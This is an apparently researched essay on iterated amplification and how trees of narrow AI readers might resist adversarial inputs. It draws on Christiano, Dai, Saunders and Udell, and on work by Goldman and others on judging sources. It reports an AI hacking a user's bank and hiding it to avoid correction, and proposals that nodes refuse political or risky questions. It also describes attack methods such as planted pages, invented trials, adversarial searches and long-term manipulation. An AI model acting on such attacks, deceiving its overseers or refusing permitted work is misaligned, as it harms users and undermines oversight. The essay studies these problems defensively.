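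Christiano tested the idea on some imaginary weaknesses. In the first, a reasoner fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. In meta-execution, different agents read each word of a sentence, and other agents build a representation of its meaning, such as "[x] has property [y]", where [y] points to the absence of a further property [z]. The tree may understand the sentence without any agent having seen the three words in a row.

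A node might still produce the phrase by chance while discussing the meaning. Christiano proposes that nodes vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an adversary to force any particular unusual phrase. The occasional accidents then happen independently, so reliability amplification can deal with them. This doesn't work for a common phrase. If a reasoner failed whenever it met the words "one more", Christiano would conclude that it wasn't secure enough to start with.

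This degree of care would take a great deal of work if the tree had to read everything one word at a time from the first round. Repeated rounds spread that work out. An early round might split a message into sentences, and a later one might split each sentence into words. By then, a trained model does quickly what used to take a whole group.

### Arguments that convince at every level

The second weakness is vulnerability to unreasonably compelling arguments, which convince readers whether or not they give good reasons. A superhuman intelligence might be able to write such arguments for almost any position. Being careful with individual words doesn't protect against them, because the tree eventually has to evaluate the argument.

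Christiano hoped that an amplification tree could evaluate an argument in the abstract. A node would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], and other nodes would examine the parts. He used a test to explain what goes wrong with a bad argument. If you learn that you will hear an argument from a certain source, judge it correctly, and come to believe X, you should believe X now. If you instead learn how your judgement will work and don't think that it ought to persuade you, the judgement is mistaken.

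If the tree still accepts the argument after this treatment, a node may have accepted a bad step, and splitting that step further may expose the fault. Alternatively, each step may have looked fine, but the tree was wrong to accept the sequence as a whole. The tree can check for this too, by describing its own judgement in more abstract terms and asking whether that judgement was sound.

An adversary might prepare for this too. Its argument could convince the reader, a description of the reader's judgement could convince whoever reviews it, and so on at every level. Christiano called this a fixed point. If one exists, it limits security amplification, because no number of rounds can make an attack harder to find than the fixed point is. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived so much scrutiny should count as an attack. His difficulty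 is weak evidence that none exists, since the worry was about arguments from something cleverer than he is.

Meta-execution also protects less against false facts than against bad reasoning. Suppose the seller of Y claims that a large trial of the combination found no harm, when no such trial took place. The seller then argues that large trials usually detect common harms, so the combination is unlikely to cause them. This reasoning holds up at every level of description, and splitting it into smaller steps won't reveal that the trial never happened.

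Christiano's last example is a gut reaction that nobody can break down further. For instance, a thought experiment about torture might make a person panic and answer irrationally. The tree could ask the same question in many slightly different forms, look for reasons why the reaction might be unreliable, and treat the answer as one piece of evidence among several. These precautions are the easiest of his suggestions to try on ordinary people.

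He proposed further tests of the same sort. People could act as the nodes, and experimenters could pick a simple idea and see whether the group can make good decisions about hostile input without any member ever encountering that idea. A summer of experimenting with meta-execution for programming had left him more optimistic. He later added a note to his proposal, writing that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that it had become clear that "meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain why in the note. Years later, a reader searched the forum where the proposal appears and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

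### Does a group of well-behaved nodes behave well?

The group might go wrong even if no node ever encounters an attack. One critic of amplification objected that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A node that only computes one logic gate is safe, but enough logic gates can run any program, including a dangerous one.

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique of Christiano's method, includes his reply that he was not arguing from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole. He thought systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them in ways that don't introduce it. This answers the logic gates example, because somebody has to choose the program and can choose one without harmful optimisation. But it requires people to recognise harmful optimisation,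 which Christiano considered an open theoretical problem.

In a large group, some ways of phrasing answers or dividing up work will also spread through the tree because they succeed, and these patterns might come to promote their own survival instead of helping the user. Christiano thought that security and reliability amplification, applied to whole groups, could probably deal with this, although he called the subject complicated and confusing.

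### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

These proposals change the kind of overseer at each node more than it may first appear. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can. They only have to be trying to help, and can respond to any request in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This limit applies to answers from other nodes as well as to the original question, but the overseer can pass on material without reading it.

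Saunders worked out how much could fit into sets of the two sizes that Christiano had discussed:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first two rows differ because English is predictable. Few words are likely to follow "take this medicine with a glass of", for example. Each word of ordinary prose therefore adds only two or three bits, while an arbitrary word from a list of 10,000 adds about 13. An adversary can use any sequence of words, so a rule that only limits nodes to ten words would allow about 10⁴⁰ different inputs. To keep to 10⁸, nodes must also refuse any piece that isn't on the list of allowed pieces.

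Because the list of permitted inputs is finite, somebody could record what the overseer does with each one and replace the overseer with a table of the results. As Saunders pointed out, anyone who doubts that copies of a lookup table could do some task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it. At Christiano's rate of 200,000 questions a year, covering 10⁸ inputs would take one person 500 years, or 500 people one year. Such a table is impossible for 10³⁰ inputs, which is another reason to prefer the smaller number.

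The table makes the node far easier to check. It also moves the hard thinking to the people who write the table, since they must decide in advance how to split up every question and which ways of splitting it are safe. A safety team could instead write a manual and train people to follow it. Those people would act as a compressed version of a table too large to write down, and they could understand a misspelled question that the table couldn't handle. With so little to read, though, they would notice few mistakes of other kinds.

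It is uncertain whether anything so limited can be intelligent. Christiano hoped that enough copies of a limited overseer could reason as well as any group of people, apart from the knowledge they lose by working in small pieces. If so, a simple core of questions and answers, used often enough, would be sufficient for very sophisticated thought. He thought that if amplification works at all, there is about an even chance that it will use a core people understand. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messy core learned from people.

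Christiano did have one encouraging example, a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears. Asked to justify this, the debater says that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could follow the same steps in reverse to recognise the cat from single pixels. He had played only three rounds, among colleagues, which doesn't establish much, but the game illustrates how a tree might understand a picture that no single node has seen in full.

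Saunders thought that a high-bandwidth tree would think like people, with their common sense, and that engineers could build some version of it straight away. Its weakness was that it wouldn't stay secure as it grew. More copies mean a greater chance that one goes wrong, and a corrupted copy can write long messages that corrupt others. A low-bandwidth tree gives up much of the common sense to prevent this. Saunders described it as people working out how to reason explicitly and an AI learning from the result, instead of an AI learning to reason from people. Christiano thought low bandwidth was the most likely solution to the security problem, but he didn't rule out keeping high-bandwidth overseers and training the final model to behave well even on its worst inputs.

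### A web page in ten-word pieces

Neither Christiano nor Saunders worked through a web page example, so this arithmetic only illustrates their ideas. An 800-word page from the live search about drugs X and Y, split into ten-word pieces, needs 80 leaves. If each answer is at most five words long, a parent can read two at a time and stay within ten words. Joining the 80 answers in pairs takes 79 more nodes on seven levels, for a total of 159. A joint answer from four pages of the same length takes 639 nodes.

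Limiting how much each reasoner reads reduces the number of possible inputs anyone has to check. Ten words of typical English carry about 27 bits, so a leaf that reads only ten words has about 10⁸ possible inputs. An 800-word page carries about 2,100 bits, so there are roughly 10⁶⁴⁰ such pages, and no one could test a meaningful share of them.

An adversary can search as well. Someone who tests 10⁹ versions of a text on a copy of the node and publishes the one that works best has applied about 30 bits of selection. Testing 10⁸ random inputs corresponds to about 27 bits, and the three-bit difference is a factor of ten. If one input in a billion is an attack, designers who test 10⁸ random inputs have about a 10% chance of finding one, while an adversary who tests 10⁹ has about a 63% chance.

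Running 10⁹ tests on human nodes would take 5,000 person-years at Christiano's rate. Running them on a language model takes only computing time, provided that the adversary has access to the same model or one with similar weaknesses. The designers can run more tests too. But Christiano's guess that deliberate searching finds attacks ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling applies to both sides, so neither can assume that the other will search at random.

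If the designers check all 10⁸ permitted inputs and the node refuses everything else, an adversary gains nothing against that node by searching for longer. This protection depends on the checkers recognising failures when they see them. When Wei Dai and Christiano discussed training systems against teams of attackers, Dai objected that there were bound to be serious failures a human judge wouldn't recognise. An adversary can also still choose which 80 harmless pieces to put on the page and in what order, so the remaining risk lies in how the tree combines them.

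Distillation brings back a danger that reading in small pieces had removed. A model trained to imitate the 159 nodes could take in all 800 words at once, like the model in the 2018 experiment, and security would then depend on its own resistance to attack. Christiano was clear that security amplification can remove only the weaknesses that come from the overseer, not those a model picks up in training.

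### Outside facts as a separate problem

Limiting a node to short pieces of text does not protect it from false claims that are themselves short. The false claim "A large trial found the combination safe" is only seven words long, and nothing in it would stop a node from trying to help.

Low-bandwidth nodes also need outside sources more than well-informed people would. Christiano accepted that using these sources involves a tradeoff between benefit and risk, but hoped he had at least "potentially isolated" the problem. The nodes would learn to reason from small questions that people had checked. Facts about drugs would come in under a separate policy for using sources, and the system would keep them in a store of information.

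Isolation is useful if designers can inspect the store, or empty it and start again, without retraining the reasoner. But the policy must still determine whether the regulator or the seller of Y is right. If it accepts the invented trial, every node that later consults the store will receive the trial as established fact.

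## The case that outside knowledge cannot be taken in safely

In 2018 Wei Dai argued against Christiano's hope that designers could keep outside facts separate from the training of the nodes. A tree of narrow readers would need outside sources for more than facts about drugs, because it would also have lost much of what people know about language and one another. It would have to relearn from outsiders how to tell what a user wants, and Dai saw no safe way to do that.

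### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Fluent translators can't list everything they know. They learned from whole sentences in context, and they can't recall much of that knowledge when they see only two words at a time. Dai thought the same was true of corrigibility, by which he meant being helpful to users while keeping them in control. When he examined how he tries to do this himself, he found that he builds a picture of the user from whatever he knows, including his general sense of what people are like, and uses it to work out what a request means. He then looks for an action that satisfies the request, fits the user's morals and, above all, leaves the user in charge. He couldn't have written down how he does most of this.

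A node draws on outside knowledge whenever it splits a question, since it has to decide what the asker meant. Under security amplification, however, other nodes split up that decision too, and no node sees the whole request. Christiano accepted that this would leave an "impoverished overseer" who could handle only the billion or so most common queries. Dai argued that the lost skills would include those that safety depends on. A reader with a limited knowledge of the language takes requests too literally without realising it, because noticing that a sentence has two meanings requires knowing the language well.

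For example, someone who asks whether drug X is safe with drug Y may have taken both an hour ago. A pharmacist might guess this from how they phrase the question. A node that receives only "Is [1] safe with [2]?" doesn't get the wording that could suggest it.

### Large pieces and small pieces

Christiano proposed that the tree relearn lost skills from its surroundings, as his translation tree does when it consults a dictionary. To relearn helpfulness, the tree would study texts and recordings and question people until it had a working account of what requests mean and what users want. It would store this account in compressed form and use it to split up questions more sensibly.

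Dai replied that the outside teachers have the same weakness as the original overseer. If the tree shows them large pieces of material, it may corrupt them, and what it then learns from them about helpfulness will be corrupt too. If it shows them only small pieces, they can't apply what they know, so the tree doesn't get the information it needs. He saw no clear way for a tree to learn corrigibility safely.

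The danger from large pieces depends on how easily people go wrong. In a related discussion, Dai compared people with machine learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data. He suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small region of possible inputs, whose edges are hard to define. Another researcher answered that people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. Dai agreed that people feel confused when their intuition and their reasoning disagree. But both can err in the same direction, and he suggested that cults and conspiracy theories are examples of people already exploiting this. Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, though he and Dai differed somewhat over how much priority the problem deserves. Their main dispute was whether small pieces must leave out something essential.

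### The journal article, read both ways

Dai wrote about people the tree consults, but a node that reads a document faces the same choice. For example, a node might read the journal article on drugs X and Y, in which twelve volunteers took both drugs, the level of X in their blood doubled, and nobody fell ill.

A leaf that reads single sentences can report each of these facts, but no single sentence shows that the study is too small. If the combination harmed one patient in 50, there would still be a 78% chance that all twelve volunteers stayed well (0.98¹²). Another node can do that calculation once it has the number of volunteers and the number who fell ill, so the inference is still possible when the tree reads in small pieces, but only if some node identifies the need for it.

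Omissions are harder to find. Suppose the researchers took blood samples but never recorded anyone's heartbeat. A pharmacologist who read the whole article might well notice, because an experienced reader would expect such a recording. But no sentence contains the omission, so a leaf that reads one sentence can't find it. The tree could ask every leaf whether its sentence mentions a heart recording, and conclude from 200 answers of "no" that there wasn't one. To ask that question, though, a node must first know that the recording ought to be there, and experts learn what to expect from years of reading whole articles.

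A leaf that reads the whole article can use that expertise, but it is also exposed to everything else in the text. The text is far too long for anyone to have checked every possible version in advance. This article is honest, but the leaf can't know that before it starts reading. The seller of Y could publish a similar article and choose every detail for its effect on the leaf, or hide an attack input near the end.

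The dilemma holds only if no intermediate amount of text is both safe and useful for a leaf to read. A leaf might read one paragraph at a time, or the methods section without the results. Dai didn't show that every intermediate option fails, and nobody in the discussion measured how much understanding readers lose, or how much danger they avoid, as the pieces get smaller. Both Dai and Saunders wanted experiments.

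### Mistakes and betrayals

Dai tested Christiano's position with an example in which he asks an AI to make him some money and it hacks into his bank undetected, because it hasn't understood that this is against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable AI could probably avoid. It would be a betrayal if the AI hid the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. Such an AI has to actively work against the user, and Christiano thought designers had a better chance of preventing that than of preventing every mistake.

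The effort premise of the safety argument requires an honest attempt but allows wrong answers, so a node with a poor grasp of language can still satisfy it. This answers the claim that narrow readers lose the ability to help. Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, having thought it required nearly human skill at understanding the user. But he objected that an AI might be so wrong about what people value that it no longer makes sense to describe it as trying to do what they want. Christiano had no formal definition that would mark that point.

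Christiano's case for good outcomes depends on ability as well as good intentions. He hoped to find a core of reasoning that never works against the user and becomes more competent as the tree grows, including at modelling the user and detecting ambiguity. He agreed that a small core couldn't do these things reliably, and expected it would probably have to consult the outside world. He also needed to assume, for example, that an AI able to devise a plan that scores well because it kills somebody can also notice that the plan kills somebody.

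If the core grows as hoped, the tree's initial ignorance isn't a problem, provided that the tree does nothing dangerous before it has caught up. Dai doubted that it would stay safe until then. He thought that in the meantime the AI would either refuse everything except mechanical tasks or keep making mistakes like the one with the bank, so at around human-level ability it would be either dangerous or not generally useful. Christiano didn't think it would necessarily be much more dangerous than a human assistant.

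Another participant worried that the AI might not recognise which decisions were important enough to bring to the user. Christiano replied that it takes little wisdom to see that an action is irreversible or uses up a lot of resources. That seems right for placing an order with a pharmacy, but it helps less with the drug question, where the serious mistake is a reassuring answer that looks like any other.

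Christiano called Dai's post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his own best guess about how amplification could work. That seems fair, though in his replies he said little about the choice between reading in large pieces and small ones. A core that improves by consulting outside sources must still read them in pieces of some size, and he didn't identify a size both safe and informative.

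### What the tree adds to its sources

Even if the tree could learn safely from outside sources, Dai wasn't sure why anyone would want the tree. Its lower nodes would contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, so designers could train an ordinary model on the same sources instead.

Saunders answered that designers have plenty of time to prepare the people at the nodes, with training, a manual and tests by colleagues who try to make them fail. Dai thought that a manual good enough to let such limited readers detect ambiguity would amount to an algorithm for modelling people, so a computer could run it and the human readers would be unnecessary.

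Christiano gave two reasons why the tree might still help. The first is that people who read very little at a time are more flexible than handwritten code. The second, to which he gave more weight, is that a good explicit procedure may be far too slow to run. If his translation tree kept splitting a 20-word sentence in two until only single words were left, it would have about 1.8 billion ways of doing so to consider. Iterated amplification could train a fast model to approximate the result even though nobody could carry out the procedure in full.

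This directly answers the charge that the tree adds nothing. If it works, the tree lets the model learn from a standard that people understand, whereas a model trained directly on the sources picks up whatever they contain. Dai pointed out that any other method of approximation would serve as well. Christiano agreed but knew of none that could keep up with the strongest ordinary training methods.

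Dai also noted a drawback, which is that a model trained this way has to learn every intermediate skill, and some of these may be harder to learn than the final one. Models at the time could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew they couldn't learn to apply linguistics well enough to translate equally well through explicit steps. Christiano accepted this as a general limitation of iterated amplification.

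The companies that now sell research agents took the more direct route of using language models as nodes. These models learned everyday knowledge of language and people from a vast amount of text written by strangers. Such a model would understand the drug question much better than an impoverished overseer could, but an argument about trees of narrow readers gives no reason to trust it.

### Questions that change a reader's goals

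In 2022 David Udell, in a paper for a philosophy PhD programme, considered what a large tree might come across during its own research. He called a question adversarial if it would make the person at a node reconsider their goals so thoroughly that they stopped answering in good faith. His main reason for thinking such questions exist is that there are so many possible texts. Even if questions were limited to 280 characters, people would have considered only a tiny fraction of them. Human brains didn't evolve to be secure, so it would be remarkable if people had already met every text that could change their goals.

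A tree might find such texts by accident, or some process inside it might start producing them. Udell thought the second possibility much more worrying. He compared the first to picking library books at random, and the second to reading books recommended by someone who wants to convert you. In one of his examples, a node runs a program that proves theorems, and the program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture copies of the researcher unless he acts in a certain way.

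Udell still thought designers could manage the problem. He proposed tight limits on what nodes can send each other, and rules that forbid nodes to run unrestricted searches and tell them to decline political questions. A second set of nodes could read the transcripts of the first for signs of disloyalty, which would roughly double the cost. Whenever research looked too risky, the tree would reply that it couldn't explore the question safely. This would make the tree safer but less capable, and Udell expected it to compete poorly with other AI systems. Joe Collman doubted that the rules would always hold, since a node might meet stronger reasons to break them than any it had met in training.

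The research room in Udell's paper has a library and a powerful computer, but no internet connection. Dai asked about adversaries outside the tree, who could use AI to search for a message that looks innocent but triggers an adversarial question somewhere inside it. Udell answered that he had imagined a world in which no AI-assisted adversary could yet reach the tree. He also agreed with another commenter that hostile examples matter less when nobody powerful is looking for them. Live search gives outsiders a way to reach the tree and a reason to look for such examples, so his optimism doesn't extend to a tree that reads the web.

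Refusing to read outside material would limit what the tree can answer. Dai asked whether the tree would have to give up on moral and political questions, and Udell thought it would, until a later and more capable AI could handle them. The drug question isn't political, but a rule against reading anything a hostile author might have written would exclude most of the web.

### AI assistants that screen messages

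Another option is to let an AI assistant examine outside text before anyone reads it. Christiano described a future in which automated systems screen most of his messages and tell him what effect the sender intends. Dai asked how these systems would deal with an attacker who tells an AI to chat with Christiano, perhaps for years, until he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. The attacker's AI would also try to avoid suspicion, so each message would look like part of a normal conversation about morals.

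Dai guessed that the screening system would predict what the sender might naturally say and flag anything unusual. He disliked this because people who had honestly changed their minds would look manipulated and would risk losing contact with their friends if they spoke up. Moral progress would then depend on which ideas the system predicted.

Christiano had in mind a different filter that examines a message's effect on its reader instead of judging the sender. He thought recognising manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to mislead the reader most, a defender of equal ability will expect the same effect.

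He also gave a more exact version. Let X be the judgement he would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement he actually reaches, and X″ his AI's best guess at X after seeing X′. An attacker sends a message to distort X′. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move, because the AI can foresee the same distortion and correct for it. In an amplification tree, X′ might be a leaf's verdict on the seller's page and X″ its parent's estimate. If the parent knows that the page would make any leaf answer "safe", it learns nothing from that answer.

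Christiano listed some complications, including that nobody has defined ideal deliberation. The condition about knowledge is the hardest one for a tree that reads the web to meet. Christiano considered an attacker who drafts a few messages that an ordinary person might write and sends only the most persuasive. The defender never sees the discarded drafts, so it can't immediately tell whether a persuasive message is manipulative or simply right. He expected the pattern to emerge after several messages.

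Manipulation is much easier to detect across several messages than in one. Suppose the attacker writes eight drafts of each message and sends the most persuasive, and the screening system knows how persuasive natural messages usually are. Ten of the attacker's messages in a row will then all be more persuasive than the median natural message about 96% of the time, compared with about one time in a thousand for an honest writer. But the seller of Y needs to publish only one page, and even a single message that ranks at the very top raises the odds of manipulation at most eightfold.

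Christiano thought this gap in the defence could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but the reader and the AI do not, or when the AI has to defer to other people's judgement for safety reasons. But a tree consults outside sources because it lacks knowledge that other people have. For example, the seller knows that the large trial of X and Y never took place, but the screening system may lack that information.

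Dai was more concerned about false philosophical claims, which neither a person nor an AI may know how to check. Christiano suggested that people could tell their AI not to treat untrusted text as evidence about what is good, and could postpone the hardest moral questions. The tree can't postpone the drug question in the same way, because answering it requires somebody else's evidence.

### What would make the safety argument fail

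The conclusion of the safety argument is only that the tree will keep trying to help. Showing that the tree would be slow, ignorant or literal-minded makes this conclusion less valuable but doesn't refute it.

The difference is easier to state with three sizes of text, if size stands in roughly for complexity:

- s is the largest piece of outside text that a node can read without exposure to an attack that an adversary could feasibly find.
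- h is the smallest piece from which the tree can learn enough to keep trying to help, which includes recognising when to ask the user or admit ignorance.
- u is the smallest piece from which it can learn enough to give useful answers.

If u is larger than s, a secure tree stays honest but is of little use on questions that need outside knowledge. This weakens the case for building one, because people will be tempted to use something less safe. To defeat the safety argument, a sceptic has to show that h is larger than s for every way of splitting up the material, after any number of rounds of amplification, and even if the tree may decline to answer. Every tree that relied on outside sources would then have to either give its nodes inputs they can't handle or leave them without the knowledge they need to keep trying to help.

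Most of Dai's examples, such as the missed ambiguities and the hacked bank, suggest that u is larger than s. He also argued that helpfulness itself plausibly rests on knowledge people can't put into words, though he didn't prove it. If it does, that is a reason to think h is larger than s too. A node needs very little knowledge to answer "I don't know" but more to recognise when it should, and neither Dai nor Christiano could say how much.

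## The case for judging sources by decomposition

Dai objected that narrow readers lose the feel for a text that experts rely on. A supporter of amplification can reply that judging a source takes less of this feel than judging its argument. Whether a source deserves trust is a question like any other, so nodes can split it into smaller ones. Many of these are factual questions about where a page came from and who gains from it.

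### The source-checking tree

Among the four pages on drugs X and Y, the one that most needs checking is the seller's, with its invented trial. A node that wants to know whether to believe it could ask:

- Does this page give good reason to think that X and Y are safe together?
  - Who published it?
    - Which person or company owns the site?
    - Do the authors it names work where it places them?
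  - What is the publisher's record?
    - Which of the publisher's earlier claims can anyone now check?
    - How many of those were right?
  - What are the publisher's interests?
    - Who earns money from sales of X or Y?
    - Is the publisher one of them?
  - Do others confirm the claim independently?
    - Does a public register list the trial?
    - Did other pages that mention the trial take it from this one?
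  - Would the page exist if the claim were false?

Most of the answers are a name, a number, or yes or no, so nodes that can read very little can handle them. The node that looks up the site's owner doesn't need to read the seller's argument.

The last question matters most, because it determines how much the page counts as evidence. By Bayes' rule, a page multiplies the odds of a claim by

P(page exists | claim is true) / P(page exists | claim is false).

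The seller would publish the same page in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the page is not evidence either way. The study of twelve volunteers had a 78% chance of missing a harm to one patient in 50, so its result multiplies the odds against such a harm by only about 1.3 (1/0.78). If the regulator would issue a warning for 90% of harmful combinations and 5% of harmless ones, its warning multiplies the odds of harm by 18. The 90% and 5% are invented, and a real tree would have to estimate them, but the calculation shows why one short warning can outweigh a long and detailed page.

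### What a layperson can find out about an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed similar questions for people who have to choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, described a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't trust his own opinion enough to decide between them. The problem is an old one, since Plato had Socrates wonder whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman thought that novices could often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

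- the arguments that the experts give, and how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their track records

He distinguished esoteric statements, which only an expert can check, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check too. Whether Y blocks a certain enzyme is esoteric for most people, but whether the publisher sells Y is not. The source-checking tree replaces esoteric questions with exoteric ones wherever it can, so nodes with no knowledge of pharmacology can answer most of its questions.

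A novice can also learn something from an argument between experts he can't follow. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. A node might find, for example, that doctors have asked the seller where the trial appeared and never got a reply. Goldman warned against giving much weight to quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

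On interests, he cited a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses funded by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Because the analyses were economic, these figures don't directly measure bias about safety. Companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, company funding is a good reason for a node to give a report's favourable conclusion less weight.

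Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence a novice has about which experts to trust. Novices can use them even if they couldn't judge an expert's answers when they were given, because a statement that only experts can assess can later become one that anyone can check. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also give some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

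Goldman pointed out that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record. A tree can look up such a record if somebody has kept one. It can also judge the issue while judging the people who testify about it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, distinguishes these two tasks and considers the first very unpromising for a novice because experts have so much more training. In a tree, some nodes can work out how the two drugs interact while others find out who published what, and the top node can look more closely where their answers conflict.

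### How fact-checkers read

Professional fact-checkers already judge websites in this way. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed ten historians with doctorates, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites and searched for information on social and political issues. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it closely, and they often fell for features that are easy to fake, such as official-looking logos and domain names. The fact-checkers soon opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind the site, and only then read it more carefully. They often reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

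In one task, participants compared the websites of two medical organisations. According to MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do*, a review of Wineburg's account, many historians judged the sites by details such as fonts and footnotes, and some wrongly chose the less reputable organisation. The review suggests that their profession may have misled them. Scholars are used to publications whose editors and reviewers monitor the citations, but nobody does this for an unfamiliar website. A leaf that reads only the seller's imitation of a reference site could make the same mistake.

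Lateral reading also has a security benefit. A tree that looks up a page's publisher before opening the page can reject some pages unread, so any attack input in them never reaches a node.

However, the study doesn't show that a tree would do as well by copying the fact-checkers' steps. The groups were small, and they differed in training as well as in method. Fact-checkers also looked through the search results before opening any of them, a practice Wineburg and McGrew called click restraint. To do this well, they drew on what they knew about different sites and how search engines rank them. Some historians and students left the original page but then clicked on whatever ranked highest, and early versions of Anthropic's research agents similarly tended to choose content farms. Knowing which result to open may be partly the sort of knowledge that Dai thought people couldn't put into words.

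### Why agreement can mislead

Checking whether other sources confirm a claim is hard because a tree also has to work out how they came to agree. Suppose a claim has even odds of being true before the tree reads any sources, and each source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A source that supports the claim then multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2, which is 4. Three independent sources that support it raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if two of them copied the third, the three together raise the odds to only 4 to 1, because the copies would repeat the third source whether it was right or wrong.

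Goldman proved the general point with two experts X and Y who both believe a hypothesis H. Write X(H) for "X believes H", and similarly for Y. Their joint evidence multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)].

The first factor is what X contributes and the second is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. The factor is still 1 if Y follows X in only 40% of cases, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Y adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false. This can happen if Y ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasoning and found none.

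Many real pages fall in between. Suppose a second page copies the first page 80% of the time and otherwise checks the claim with the usual 80% accuracy. If the first page supports the claim, the second will support it with probability 0.96 when the claim is true and 0.84 when it is false. The second page's support therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.14 instead of 4.

An adversary can exploit a tree that ignores this. Suppose that five planted pages call the combination of X and Y safe and two honest pages correctly call it dangerous. If the tree treats all seven as independent and 80% accurate, the odds are 4⁵ to 4², or 64 to 1, that the combination is safe. If it finds that the five pages have one author, they count as a single source and the odds become 4 to 1 that the combination is dangerous. If it also finds that this author would have called the combination safe regardless,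 the planted pages provide no evidence and the odds rise to 16 to 1 that it is dangerous. The tree reads the same seven pages each time, and the odds change only because of what it finds out about who wrote them. Systems that give each page to a separate reader and let the readers vote have the same problem.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replied that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A copied opinion can add evidence if the copier chooses carefully whom to copy. A hospital that repeats the regulator's warning word for word hasn't tested the drugs, but it may have learned from experience that the regulator is reliable. Its choice to repeat the warning is then some evidence that the warning is right. This fits Goldman's formula, because such a hospital would be less likely to repeat a false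 warning than a true one. A tree should therefore give a copy little extra weight by default, and more only if a node finds out why the copier chose that source.

Honest publishers also spread errors by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread across many sources.

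### Truth-discovery algorithms

When many sources give answers to many questions, a program can estimate their track records without knowing the right answers in advance. A truth-discovery algorithm starts with a guess about how accurate each source is, uses it to estimate which answers are true, and then uses those answers to improve the guess. In 2009 Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, added a way of detecting copies. Their method works as follows:

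1. Give every source the same starting accuracy, such as 80%.
2. Estimate how likely each pair of sources is to involve copying.
3. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, counting likely copies for less. Convert the totals into probabilities.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of the answers it gave.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the accuracies settle.

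A source's weight is ln(nA/(1 − A)), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers to the question. With one possible false answer and an accuracy of 0.8, the weight is ln 4. Adding ln 4 for each source is the same as multiplying the odds by 4 for each source, as in the calculation for X and Y.

The program finds copies by looking for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right, but a question has many possible wrong answers, and independent sources rarely give the same one. Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources then give the same false answer to a question with probability 0.2²/100, or 0.0004, while a source and its copier do so with probability of about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies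 the odds of copying by about 400, while a shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2 and a disagreement cuts them to a fifth.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3 and added some errors, so a simple majority vote gets three of the five wrong. Once the program estimates that copying is likely, the answers that sources 3, 4 and 5 share count for about 1.25 votes instead of 3, which corrects two of the three errors. On the remaining question, sources 1 and 2 disagree, so each of their answers has one vote and the copied answer still wins. But source 1 has agreed with the likely truth more often than the others, so its answers gain weight each round, and by the fourth round all five answers are correct. The program's final estimates of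 accuracy are 97% for source 1 and 21% for source 5.

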